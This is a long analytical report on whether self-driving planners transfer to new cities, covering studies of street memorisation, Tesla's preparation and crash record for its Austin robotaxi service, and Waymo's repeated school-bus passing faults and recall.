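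Each of these experiments stays within one dataset, so they reveal little about the effect of changing sensors. The 2021 Lyft study offers some evidence on this. Adding high-grade recordings to the cheaper data helped, and the researchers think this was because it narrowed the gap between the training sensors and the car's.

### What a map or a little local data recovers

Companies commonly collect new human driving data when they enter a city, as Waymo set out to do in Tokyo in 2025. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tried to adapt the Boston planner to Singapore without such data. They built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, and filled it with copies of the planner. They then trained the copies with reinforcement learning, rewarding each for reaching its destination and penalising it for colliding, leaving the road or departing too far from its original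 behaviour.

The resulting planners reached their destination in 87 to 94 per cent of scenes, and failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36 to 0.9 per cent. Adding human driving from Singapore brought only a modest further improvement. The same kind of practice on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore, apparently because the planner needed to practise on the local road layout.

These success rates measure only whether a car arrives, not how well it drives. Recorded human drives, converted into the simulator's coarse steps, succeeded in only 88 per cent of scenes. A separate measure of how closely the planners matched real traffic rose from 0.68 to about 0.76, below the human drives' 0.81.

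Adapting SparseDrive to Singapore during testing recovered 10 to 36 per cent of its lost accuracy, depending on the district. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, instead train on the local scenes where the model's predictions are most uncertain. They report better results than with ordinary fine-tuning.

In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied how little local data might be enough to adapt a driving planner to a new area. They took a planner with a separate add-on module for each of four training areas and tested it in three new areas of Japan. Even choosing the best module for each scene with hindsight reduced their error measure by only 0.9 metres, from 13.7 metres. Retraining on 20 scenes from one of the new areas, together with 200 old scenes, reduced the average error across all three areas from 12.4 to 6.9 metres.

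The old scenes mainly prevented forgetting. When the team fine-tuned on the 20 new scenes alone, the planner did at least as well in the new areas, but its errors in the four original areas rose by a combined 23 metres. With the old scenes included, the combined rise was 0.9 metres. This supports *DriveFoundry*'s practice of mixing corrections with older data. A company that tunes its model for a second city without including older data could make it worse in the first.

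The gains in the new areas are less certain. The error measure is the largest sideways distance between the planned trajectory and the line of the starting lane, so a correct turn counts as an error. The 20 local scenes also contained no other road users. In a separate experiment on nuPlan, the team fine-tuned a planner on three cities and tested it in the fourth. The error measure improved in every case, but closed-loop driving got worse in all four cities. In Singapore, the driving score fell from 0.86 to 0.60.

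Broad pretraining seems to help most when a new city resembles places in the model's training data. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues interpret the British company Wayve's 500-city tour this way, and say cities with very different traffic still require local driving data. Rowe and colleagues' model transferred well from Japan to Waymo's scenes despite the change of driving side. However, it was tested only in open loop, which does not rule out the kind of closed-loop failure that occurred on nuPlan.

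### Remembering a street

A model can score well in a familiar city because it has memorized the streets. Researchers first documented this in models that draw road maps from camera images. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that such models could accurately map test locations by recalling training examples from nearby.

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) looked for the same effect in driving. They found that 89.6 per cent of test scenes in NAVSIM, the benchmark whose rule-based score Song and colleagues examined, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the data again so that training and test scenes came from different parts of the same four cities. They trained two versions of each model, one on the original training set and one on the new one, and tested both on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the first version could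 have seen the same places in training, on other drives.

| Model | Places may be familiar | Places are new | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Control without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are the strongest evidence. Almost all of the advantage of training on the original division came from places where one of its training drives had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Elsewhere, the two versions of each model were about equal for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR. LTF did better with the new division, but that result depended on about ten drives in Singapore.

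DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map of their surroundings, which shows directly what they remember. In familiar places, DiffusionDrive mapped road hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible road. The advantage in driving remained when the researchers removed the map task from training, so the models had remembered places without being trained to draw maps.

The score exaggerates some of these differences, because a plan that leaves the road by a few decimetres gets zero. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, such a small shift lowered the score from 98 to 0. But DiffusionDrive lost almost half of its missing points by leaving the road by more than half a metre.

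Poh and colleagues also tested SparseDrive on unfamiliar streets in Boston and Singapore, after training it on other parts of both cities. Its average distance from the recorded drives rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres. The model trained only in Boston had lost three to five times as much accuracy in Singapore. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training data, but it suggests that a new city brings difficulties beyond unfamiliar streets.

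Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, concluded instead that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's performance. When they removed Pittsburgh from the model's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Removing two simulated towns from another training set raised the model's success rate in those towns from 24.1 to 27.7 per cent.

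Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF, and both lost about 11 points there but less than one point in the other cities. The control without sensors lost 3.3 points, so roughly 7 of the 11 points depended on having seen the city. The studies used different models and tests. Löwens and colleagues' score includes rendered views from positions off the recorded path, which Poh and colleagues did not test. Remembering a street helps a model plan along a route it has seen, but it is unresolved whether this also helps a car that has drifted off that route.

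Löwens and colleagues also replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same location, so the model could not see the traffic. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, an easy test, compared with 93.7 with cameras. On longer closed-loop routes with more demanding traffic, its success rate was 9.5 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent with cameras.

When a company trains heavily on the routes it will serve, as Tesla reportedly did in Austin, its models' knowledge of the streets is useful while the streets stay the same but could become a hazard after roadworks. In one NAVSIM scene, the models familiar with the place reproduced its map labels even where the camera images suggested something else. The researchers did not test roads that had changed since training.

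### The same turn at a new junction

Two left turns in the NAVSIM results show that local training can help a model at one junction without teaching it the skill needed at another. At a large junction in Las Vegas, the version of LTF trained there completed the turn, while the other version turned too sharply and hit a vehicle. At a junction in Pittsburgh with a queue of waiting vehicles, both versions of LTF and DiffusionDrive cut the corner and hit one of them.

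Engineers can find out which of these the model has learned from a correction by testing the same manoeuvre at junctions absent from the training data. Suppose they have corrected unprotected left turns at half the junctions in a geofence. They count failures per 1,000 turns at three groups of junctions, before and after the update. The invented figures below show two possible outcomes.

| Junctions | Old model | Update learned the places | Update learned the turn |
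|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected clips in training | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| In the geofence, no corrected clips | 20 | 19 | 7 |
| Never driven in training | 30 | 29 | 12 |

The two updates look identical at the corrected junctions, which engineers would naturally check first. The second group shows whether the correction carries over to other familiar streets, and the third shows whether it carries over to new ones. Engineers also need to run the old model in all three groups, because the new junctions may be harder.

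The groups should have similar lanes, speeds and sightlines. Turns at one junction often fail for the same reason, so 1,000 turns spread over 40 junctions are better evidence than 1,000 turns at two. Ordinary training drives through the third group would spoil the comparison even without corrections, because Poh and colleagues found that just having passed a place helped.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses paired routes in simulation to measure how much worse a model drives in unfamiliar situations. Its 200 routes cover 17 new kinds of situation, and the tests showed that seven recent models relied heavily on shortcuts learned in training. This complements the junction test, because a model can fail on a familiar street when something new happens there.

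A model can fail in a new place because its training data had too few examples of some situations, rather than because it memorised the old place. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) presents a controller trained in one simulated town. On long routes in another town, it covered 85 per cent of the distance but scored only 3 out of 100 because of collisions and red-light violations. Its training clips had contained few busy junctions with traffic lights, so it had little chance to learn to handle them, even in the town where it was trained.

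Gao and colleagues' retrained lane-keeping model also improved on simulators it had not been trained on, which is some of the best evidence that a turning skill can transfer. There is no comparable result for the buses in *DTCCL*. The team could get one by withholding every recording from a few junctions, retraining on takeovers elsewhere and testing the same manoeuvres at the withheld junctions.

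## Tesla's preparation of its Austin robotaxi area

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in a small part of Austin, Texas, in June 2025. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car, ready to intervene. The cars run a modified version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance system that Tesla sells to car owners. Former employees say Tesla spent months preparing the software for the streets it would serve in Austin, although Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has long described FSD as able to drive on unfamiliar streets without local preparation.

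This account comes from a Reuters investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy, published in May 2026 and republished by Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. The reporters interviewed nine former annotators, whom Tesla calls data labelers, and a former self-driving engineer. They also asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the company's safety statistics.

### What Tesla's annotators did

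Hundreds of annotators in a Utah office watched video from cars driving with FSD. They marked good and bad driving and passed problems on to engineers. The former employees told Reuters they regularly saw cars fail to pull over for emergency vehicles or leave too little room for motorcyclists. Some clips showed cars hitting animals without braking, and one showed a car hitting a concrete wall on a motorway exit. Five said specific teams worked on FSD's trouble with school buses. Another team, in Palo Alto, needed special permission to view its clips, which showed near misses with pedestrians.

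Publicity influenced which faults the annotators worked on. Four former employees said managers often started projects after a news report or social media post showed FSD making a mistake. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch, blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Five former employees said speeding appeared regularly in clips, but engineers and managers treated it as a low priority. A widely shared video can reveal a real fault, but its popularity is a poor measure of how often the fault occurs.

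Two of the former employees said that the software was still erratic while they prepared for the Austin launch. Each update improved some behaviours and made others worse. Ren and colleagues saw similar regressions when they trained directly on takeovers. Screens in the Utah office showed how many miles FSD drove between driver interventions. One former employee said the figure moved "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Some of that movement may have come from changes in where people drove or how readily they intervened, rather than from the updates.

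### From a film studio to Austin

In October 2024, Tesla unveiled the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, at the Warner Bros. studio lot near Los Angeles. About 20 prototypes drove slowly around the lot with no one at the controls. Two former annotators told Reuters that staff had tested the prototypes there every night for weeks, from 6 p.m. until dawn, and filmed the route. Annotators then spent hundreds of hours labelling kerbs and road markings in the video.

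Tesla spent months preparing for Austin. It filmed the traffic lights, road signs and other features of the planned service area, and annotators labelled the video so that the software could handle difficult situations, including picking up passengers and responding to emergency vehicles. The Utah staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin. After the launch, annotators could see in the videos when remote monitors took control of the cars.

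One former employee said Tesla kept the routes to a limited area so it could train the software extensively on specific manoeuvres on particular streets. "You can't get creative outside of that," the person said.

The number of people behind each claim varies.

| Claim | Former employees who made it |
|---|---|
| Staff rehearsed and annotated the Warner Bros. route | 2 |
| Tesla filmed and annotated the Austin area | 2 |
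| The Utah staff doubled to about 300 | 3 |
| Some behaviours worsened with each update | 2 |
| Tesla trained particular manoeuvres on particular streets | 1 |
| The preparation cannot be done on a broad scale | 4 |
| Expanding safely could take years | 4 |

### How much the testimony can support

These people knew what work they had been given, and the two who described the filming in Austin had direct knowledge of it. Their accounts of the filming, the extra staff and the limited routes are consistent with each other. This is good evidence that Tesla put a great deal of labour into a small area. The most specific claim, about manoeuvres on particular streets, comes from only one person, though the other accounts would lead one to expect it.

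The testimony is much weaker evidence of how often FSD fails. Annotators see the clips that managers assign, and many of these will show bad driving because the system is meant to find faults. Reuters did not view the footage and relied on the former employees' descriptions. Tesla did not answer the reporters' detailed questions, so Reuters had no explanation from the company of what the Austin labels were for.

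That gap matters because engineers can use labelled video of a junction to build a map that the car consults while driving, to train the model, or to check the model's answers in tests. Musk's statement that the system needs no detailed local map could be literally true if Tesla used the Austin labels only for training. The model would still depend on local labelling, and Poh and colleagues' results suggest that it could memorize the streets without having a map.

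No one described a comparison of the model trained with and without the Austin recordings, so it is impossible to say whether the local work was essential or a precaution before a widely watched launch.

The claim that this work cannot be done on a broad scale is a forecast, and it depends on how much of the work must be repeated in each new area. If the Utah staff grew steadily from 150 to 300 over six months and everyone worked on Austin, the preparation took about 110 person-years of annotation. Repeating all of that for every area of similar size would be slow and expensive. A second city should need less, because clips of fire engines or passengers waiting at the kerb remain useful elsewhere, although the labels for one awkward junction are less likely to transfer.

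### Tesla's case for a general system

In 2024, Musk dismissed Waymo's "very localized solutions" as "quite fragile". In January 2025, while announcing the Austin launch to investors, he said Tesla had a "generalized AI solution" that did not need "high-precision maps of a locality". A month after the launch, he predicted the service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025, but it did not.

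Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its request for approval in Europe, describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving and uses eight cameras as its main view of the road. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD active, in countries including the United States, China, Mexico and South Korea. Tesla's engineers drove another 793,000 miles in eight European countries, and the company attributes no collisions during that driving to FSD's performance.

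This is substantial evidence that the system is general, because nobody could have annotated every street those owners used. But an attentive driver supervised every mile, and Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates. A system can drive almost anywhere with supervision and still need more work on a particular set of streets before it can drive there alone. This fits both Tesla's mileage and the former employees' account.

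The company also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each covering one encounter with something like a crosswalk or traffic light. FSD passed more than 99 per cent of them, with no safety-critical events. At roundabouts it passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 tests and failed about 77, or one in 91. A supervising driver can easily deal with a failure that rare, but a driverless taxi might have one every few days. FSD's familiarity with the fixed routes may also have raised the pass rates.

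Tesla's broader safety claims are less reliable. In 2025, its executives said that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that the company had compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with federal figures for crashes that required towing, which are often less severe. Using airbag crashes for both reduced the ratio to about three. That figure still compares fairly new Teslas with much older cars. It also compares supervised driving, on trips where owners chose to use FSD, with everyone's driving. *Article 39* acknowledges that its own fleet comparisons do not control for traffic, weather, or how often cars face unprotected turns.

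### A left turn in Jacksonville

Tesla had concentrated on a single difficult place before, a left turn in Jacksonville, Florida. Chuck Cook, a Tesla owner who tested early versions of FSD there, repeatedly filmed his car trying to turn from a side street onto a fast divided road with no traffic lights. The car had to cross several lanes of traffic coming from the left, wait in a gap in the central reservation, and then join traffic coming from the right.

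In the summer of 2022, Tesla sent its own test cars to practise the turn. The release notes for FSD Beta 10.69, released that August, mention "Chuck Cook style" unprotected left turns. According to the notes, the update lets the car accelerate more sharply when it has to pull out in front of fast traffic, positions it better in the central gap, and improves its predictions of what other vehicles waiting there will do.

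That version came before Tesla's end-to-end model, and the change in acceleration altered the planning software's limits. Tesla was therefore gathering data at one junction to fix a type of manoeuvre, more than retraining a model on human corrections. In Cook's later videos, the car completed many of the turns, although he still had to intervene on some.

The videos are useful for comparing software versions because they all show the same junction. But Tesla had practised there, so the videos show little about how the software handled similar turns elsewhere.

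### Miles with and without a monitor

Every Tesla robotaxi in Austin carried a safety monitor until 22 January 2026, when Tesla began offering rides without one in "a few" cars, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported. Some cars still had monitors in May. The change was apparently complete by August, when the crowdsourced Robotaxi Tracker logged 170 Austin rides over two weeks in 54 cars, none with a monitor. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* also reports that the tracker's creator had spent that summer as an intern with Tesla's robotaxi team, and that the tracker records only what riders and observers log.

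Without a monitor, a car is "driverless" only in the sense that nobody inside it could take over. Staff elsewhere can still advise the car or drive it, and Tesla does not publish how often they do so.

Published mileages differ mainly because they count different things.

| Date | Miles since launch | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 250,000 | Driving with a monitor |
| February 2026 | 800,000 (estimate) | Almost entirely with a monitor |
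| July 2026 | 380,000 | Driverless |
| Early September 2026 | 1 million | Driverless |
| End of September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | Driverless |
| 18 October 2026 | 3.1 million | Probably driverless |
| 2 December 2026 | 10 million | "Autonomous", not defined |

The electric vehicle news site Electrek reported the first figure from a Tesla earnings call. The February estimate comes from EVXL's blog post *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Tesla gave investors the July figure, which counts unsupervised miles, as reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Six weeks later it announced the next milestone, as reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). The fall from 800,000 to 380,000 in the table therefore reflects a change in what the figures count.

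The figure for the end of September comes from a blog critical of Tesla, Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). The October total comes from Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, as summarised in a machine-written Chinese news brief, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). The brief's total of 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) does not count driverless driving separately and includes California, where Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides. Still, it is about what the driverless fleet would have reached by then. That fleet covered 558,000 miles in the week ending 18 October, 438,000 of them in Austin, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026).

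Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not explain whether its 10 million "autonomous" miles included driving with monitors or testing before paid rides began. Other figures suggest that most of the miles were driverless. The fleet was covering about 80,000 driverless miles a day in mid-October and about 230,000 a day by early December, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). If the daily figure rose steadily, the cars added about 7 million miles in those 45 days, which together with the 3.1 million from October makes 10.1 million. Earlier driving with monitors, perhaps a million miles, is too small a share for these figures to show whether Tesla included it.

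Counts of cars have varied for similar reasons. In January 2026, Musk claimed that Tesla had 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, but the Bay Area service used human drivers. City officials put the Austin fleet at about 50 cars in the spring. Reports in August put it as low as 17, until Robotaxi Tracker improved its sources and found 54. Kothari reported that by December the tracker listed more than 1,300 vehicles across all cities, including Cybercabs.

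### The crash record

Companies must report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 in Austin. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes one between a stopped robotaxi and a city bus, and two in which robotaxis reversed into objects in car parks. Another happened in July 2025, but Tesla did not add to its report until December that the crash had caused minor injuries and sent someone to hospital.

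Motorhead later counted 43 crashes in the NHTSA reports through September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without.

| Driving | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor, to February 2026 | 14 | 800,000 (estimate) | 57,000 |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 83,000 |

The driverless crash rate is lower, but with so few crashes the difference could easily be chance. The first row is compatible with a true rate from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, and the second with a rate from one per 56,000 to one per 130,000. It is unclear whether all of the first 14 cars had monitors, although very few cars were driverless by then. Monitors presumably prevented some crashes, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many.

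Motorhead describes a surge in driverless crashes, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Mileage was also growing quickly. Interpolating between the published totals gives roughly half a million driverless miles in August and a million in September. By that estimate, the crash rate fell from one per 55,000 miles in August to one per 170,000 in September. Late reports could still raise the count, so this is not firm evidence of improvement.

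Tesla's crash rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because Tesla must report minor contacts that a human driver might never mention to the police. EVXL compared the early Austin record with a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis look almost nine times worse. In another article, Electrek estimates that human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes. Waymo reports under the same rules as Tesla, and an earlier count gave it one crash per 98,600 miles, not far from Tesla's driverless figure. None of these rates accounts for severity or fault.

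Tesla's own summaries are much more favourable. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI, told investors in July that the driverless cars had had "zero notable incidents", but the company did not define "notable". At three a month, about six driverless crashes had occurred by the end of June, so Tesla must not have counted some of the crashes it reported to NHTSA as notable.

According to DoNews, the October safety report listed no injuries or deployed airbags and estimated that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over the same distance. But Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. The two sources may classify the crash or the car differently. One injury crash would still put Tesla well below its benchmark of nine, but the comparison depends on the benchmark's accuracy, and human drivers would be expected to have fewer injury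 crashes on easier streets or at quieter hours.

In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) reports that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months in Austin. According to a Turkish report, Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver on board. Adding all eight to the passenger service's record would make the service look more dangerous than it was.

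Motorhead found in the reports that a remote employee was driving the car in five crashes. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue before the employee took control. Remote driving goes well beyond remote assistance, in which a person gives the car advice. Recordings of such moments would be useful for retraining, but an annotator would need to supply a better target because the employee's driving ended in a crash each time.

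### What a larger boundary does and does not show

The first Austin area covered streets around the city centre and South Congress Avenue. It grew from about 272 square miles earlier in 2026 to 443 in November and 689 by early December. The latest extension was mostly to the north and included the suburb of Round Rock. 凤凰网 reports that enthusiasts had found parts of the area where they could not book a ride.

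Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston in April 2026. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla robo-taxi expands to Dallas and Houston amid safety concerns* describes the service areas as small and geofenced, with few details disclosed. Reuters reporters who tried the service in both cities found long waits. On three rides in Dallas, the car left one reporter about 15 minutes' walk from a downtown destination, although it was inside the advertised area.

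At the end of October, the Dallas boundary still enclosed 31 square miles, while Houston's had just grown from about 25 square miles to 254, according to an earlier report by 凤凰网. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had 34 cars to cover the enlarged Houston area, or one for every 7.5 square miles.

San Antonio became the eighth city in November, with 274 square miles on the first day. *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026) notes that in earlier measurements in Texas, often only part of the advertised area was available for booking. A mapped boundary therefore shows where Tesla says it may offer rides, and the cars may seldom or never use some of the roads inside it.

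Houston also shows why experience in the old part of an area reveals little about the new part. By mid-October, Tesla's cars there had driven about 226,000 driverless miles, all before the first enlargement, so passenger service had produced no record on the other 229 square miles when Tesla opened them. At the fleet's average crash rate, 226,000 miles would lead to only two or three crashes, too few to judge even the original 25 square miles with much confidence.

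A citywide average can hide poor driving in one district for a long time. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week, 5 per cent of them in a newly opened suburb, and normally crashes once every 83,000 miles, or about 12 times a week. If the model were three times as likely to crash in the suburb, the total would rise to about 13. Weekly crash counts vary randomly by more than that, so the city's overall rate would still look normal.

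The choice of streets also affects the results. Reuters, as quoted by the website Live in the Future, reported that several of Tesla's new areas were "limited to less-trafficked neighborhoods outside the city centers". Starting on quiet streets is a sensible precaution, but a low crash rate there would be weak evidence of safety at busy downtown junctions. The square mileage of an extension also doesn't show what kind of streets it adds.

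In August 2026, a passenger filmed a driverless Tesla inside the Austin robotaxi area creeping towards a row of plastic posts around an extended kerb. The car reversed, moved forward again and drove through the posts. The Next Web reported that street images found by Reddit users showed the posts had been there since at least February 2024. Repeated driving in a small area should help a model learn to handle permanent obstacles like these, but faults can persist. The video does not show how often Tesla's cars had passed that corner or whether they usually managed it, and it is not known whether a remote employee approved the manoeuvre.

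The rapid growth is some evidence against the former employees' forecast that expansion would take years, at least if the new areas prove safe. Tesla could hardly have expanded this fast if it had repeated its original Austin effort for every added square mile. It has presumably found a more efficient way to do the local work, or now does less of it. If it does less, the model may have become better on unfamiliar streets, or the company may be accepting more risk there.

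Tesla could distinguish these explanations with records it probably already has. It would need to compare crashes and remote interventions per mile on similar types of road in the original area and in each extension, from the first week of service. It would also have to disclose how much annotated video from each extension was in the training data before the cars arrived. A low failure rate from the start in an extension where Tesla had collected no such video would strongly support Musk's claim.

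## Waymo's repeated fixes for school buses in Austin

Waymo also runs driverless taxis in Austin, where every bus in the city's main school district has cameras to catch vehicles that pass it illegally. The cameras recorded Waymo's cars passing buses illegally about 25 times between August 2025 and January 2026, both before and after the company installed a fix. Few robotaxi faults have such a detailed record from outside the company.

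In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until those signals end. The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

Waymo has not published how it trained any of its fixes. It may have used annotators' scores, the simulator and Critic that it uses alongside its driving model, or both. The case therefore tests whether a company can correct a known fault across a fleet, but it can't show whether scored trajectories are an effective way to do so.

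### From 19 passes to a federal query

None of the district's bus drivers had reported Waymo's cars, and staff reviewed the footage only after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. They found that Waymo's cars had been passing the district's buses since the first week of term.

On 5 November 2025, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. Austin ISD replied on 20 November with the letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), which listed 19 passes, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove on. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school travel hours until the company could guarantee that they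 would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

Those five passes are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because the cars involved may not have had it yet. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 passes to 14 November. The installation period doesn't explain the later passes. On 1 December, a car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

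| Date | Event | Passes recorded in Austin so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo tells the district that updates are in place | 14 |
| 17 November | The update reaches the last car | 19 |
| 1 December | A car passes a bus after the fix | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 20 |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more passes | 23 |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes after a wrong answer from a remote assistant | 24 |
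| 14 January | Another incident, with a bus on a special-needs route | 25 |
| Early March | The district has issued 25 tickets | 25 |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into the recall | Not published |

Waymo owns all the recalled cars and had finished updating them 23 days before it filed the recall, so none had to go back to a workshop. When it announced the recall on 5 December, Waymo said it believed the update was sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

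Also in December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed the tests (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The passes on 19 December and 12 and 14 January match that count if the tests took place in mid-December.

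### The fault described in the recall

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo left the field for the cause blank but gave an explanation in its description of the defect.

The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Afterwards, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way while the bus was still loading or unloading children.

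This was a regression. The feature had been in the cars for some time, but it caused the fault only after the new predictions were fed into it. Engineers who tested only the predictions could have seen an improvement and missed the effect on waiting cars.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then carried on. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating why their cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October, a safety committee approved an update outside the normal release schedule. With the update, making way for another vehicle no longer takes priority over waiting for a bus with active signals. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses but does not describe them or say whether it corrected the predictions themselves.

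Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the update before installing it, but gave no details of the tests. Replaying the recorded passes would be an obvious test, but a weak one. Even if the updated software waited correctly in all 19 of the district's cases, its true failure rate in similar cases could still be as high as about 15 per cent. To show that the software fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

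A large fleet can supply those quickly. In January, Waymo said that its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Engineers would still need a way to tell when each bus's signals were on without relying on the driving software, because software that misses a stop arm will also log the pass as normal driving.

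### Passes that the explanation does not cover

The dates suggest that there was more than one fault. The district recorded its first passes in the first week of term, about a month before most cars had the August release. Atlanta's schools recorded at least six passes between May and December, a period that also began before the release, according to NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents*. Waymo attributed 12 tickets to the fault, all for passes between 25 September and 14 November. The district had recorded 19 passes by then, so at least seven had a different cause or had not yet been linked to the fault by Waymo.

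In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, a researcher in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the recall explanation does not match the videos, since many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. Koopman adds that a loading bus stays where it is, so a car has no reason to make way for it. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars paused and then drove on, as they would at a stop sign, while others did not stop at all.

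Part of this mismatch may not be real. Waymo's description covers cars that were still stopping, and a car that slows briefly before carrying on can look on video as if it never reacted. The Atlanta case also fits Waymo's account fairly well. According to NHTSA, the car stopped near the front of the bus, then steered around it and drove past the students getting off. A car in that position could plausibly have registered as an obstruction. But a change of priorities would not help a car that had failed to recognise the signals.

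### A wrong answer on 12 January

The pass on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, set out in a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a clear, dry morning on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes each way and no central divider. At about 7:55, a westbound bus stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

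An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody crashed.

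The car had correctly stopped when its software requested help, but the assistant gave a wrong instruction that overrode the stop. Better answers from assistants would prevent this kind of error, but not the errors the software makes when it is confident enough not to request help.

Even when assistants are usually right, a single "No" can leave a substantial chance that a school bus's signals are on. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 90 per cent, and assistants answer correctly 99 times in 100, whether the signals are on or off. The odds that the signals are on start at 9 to 1. A "No" is 99 times as likely when they are off as when they are on, so it changes the odds to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 per cent. A car that drove on after a "No" would pass an active bus about one time in 12. If assistants are right only 95 times in 100, the figure is about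 one in three.

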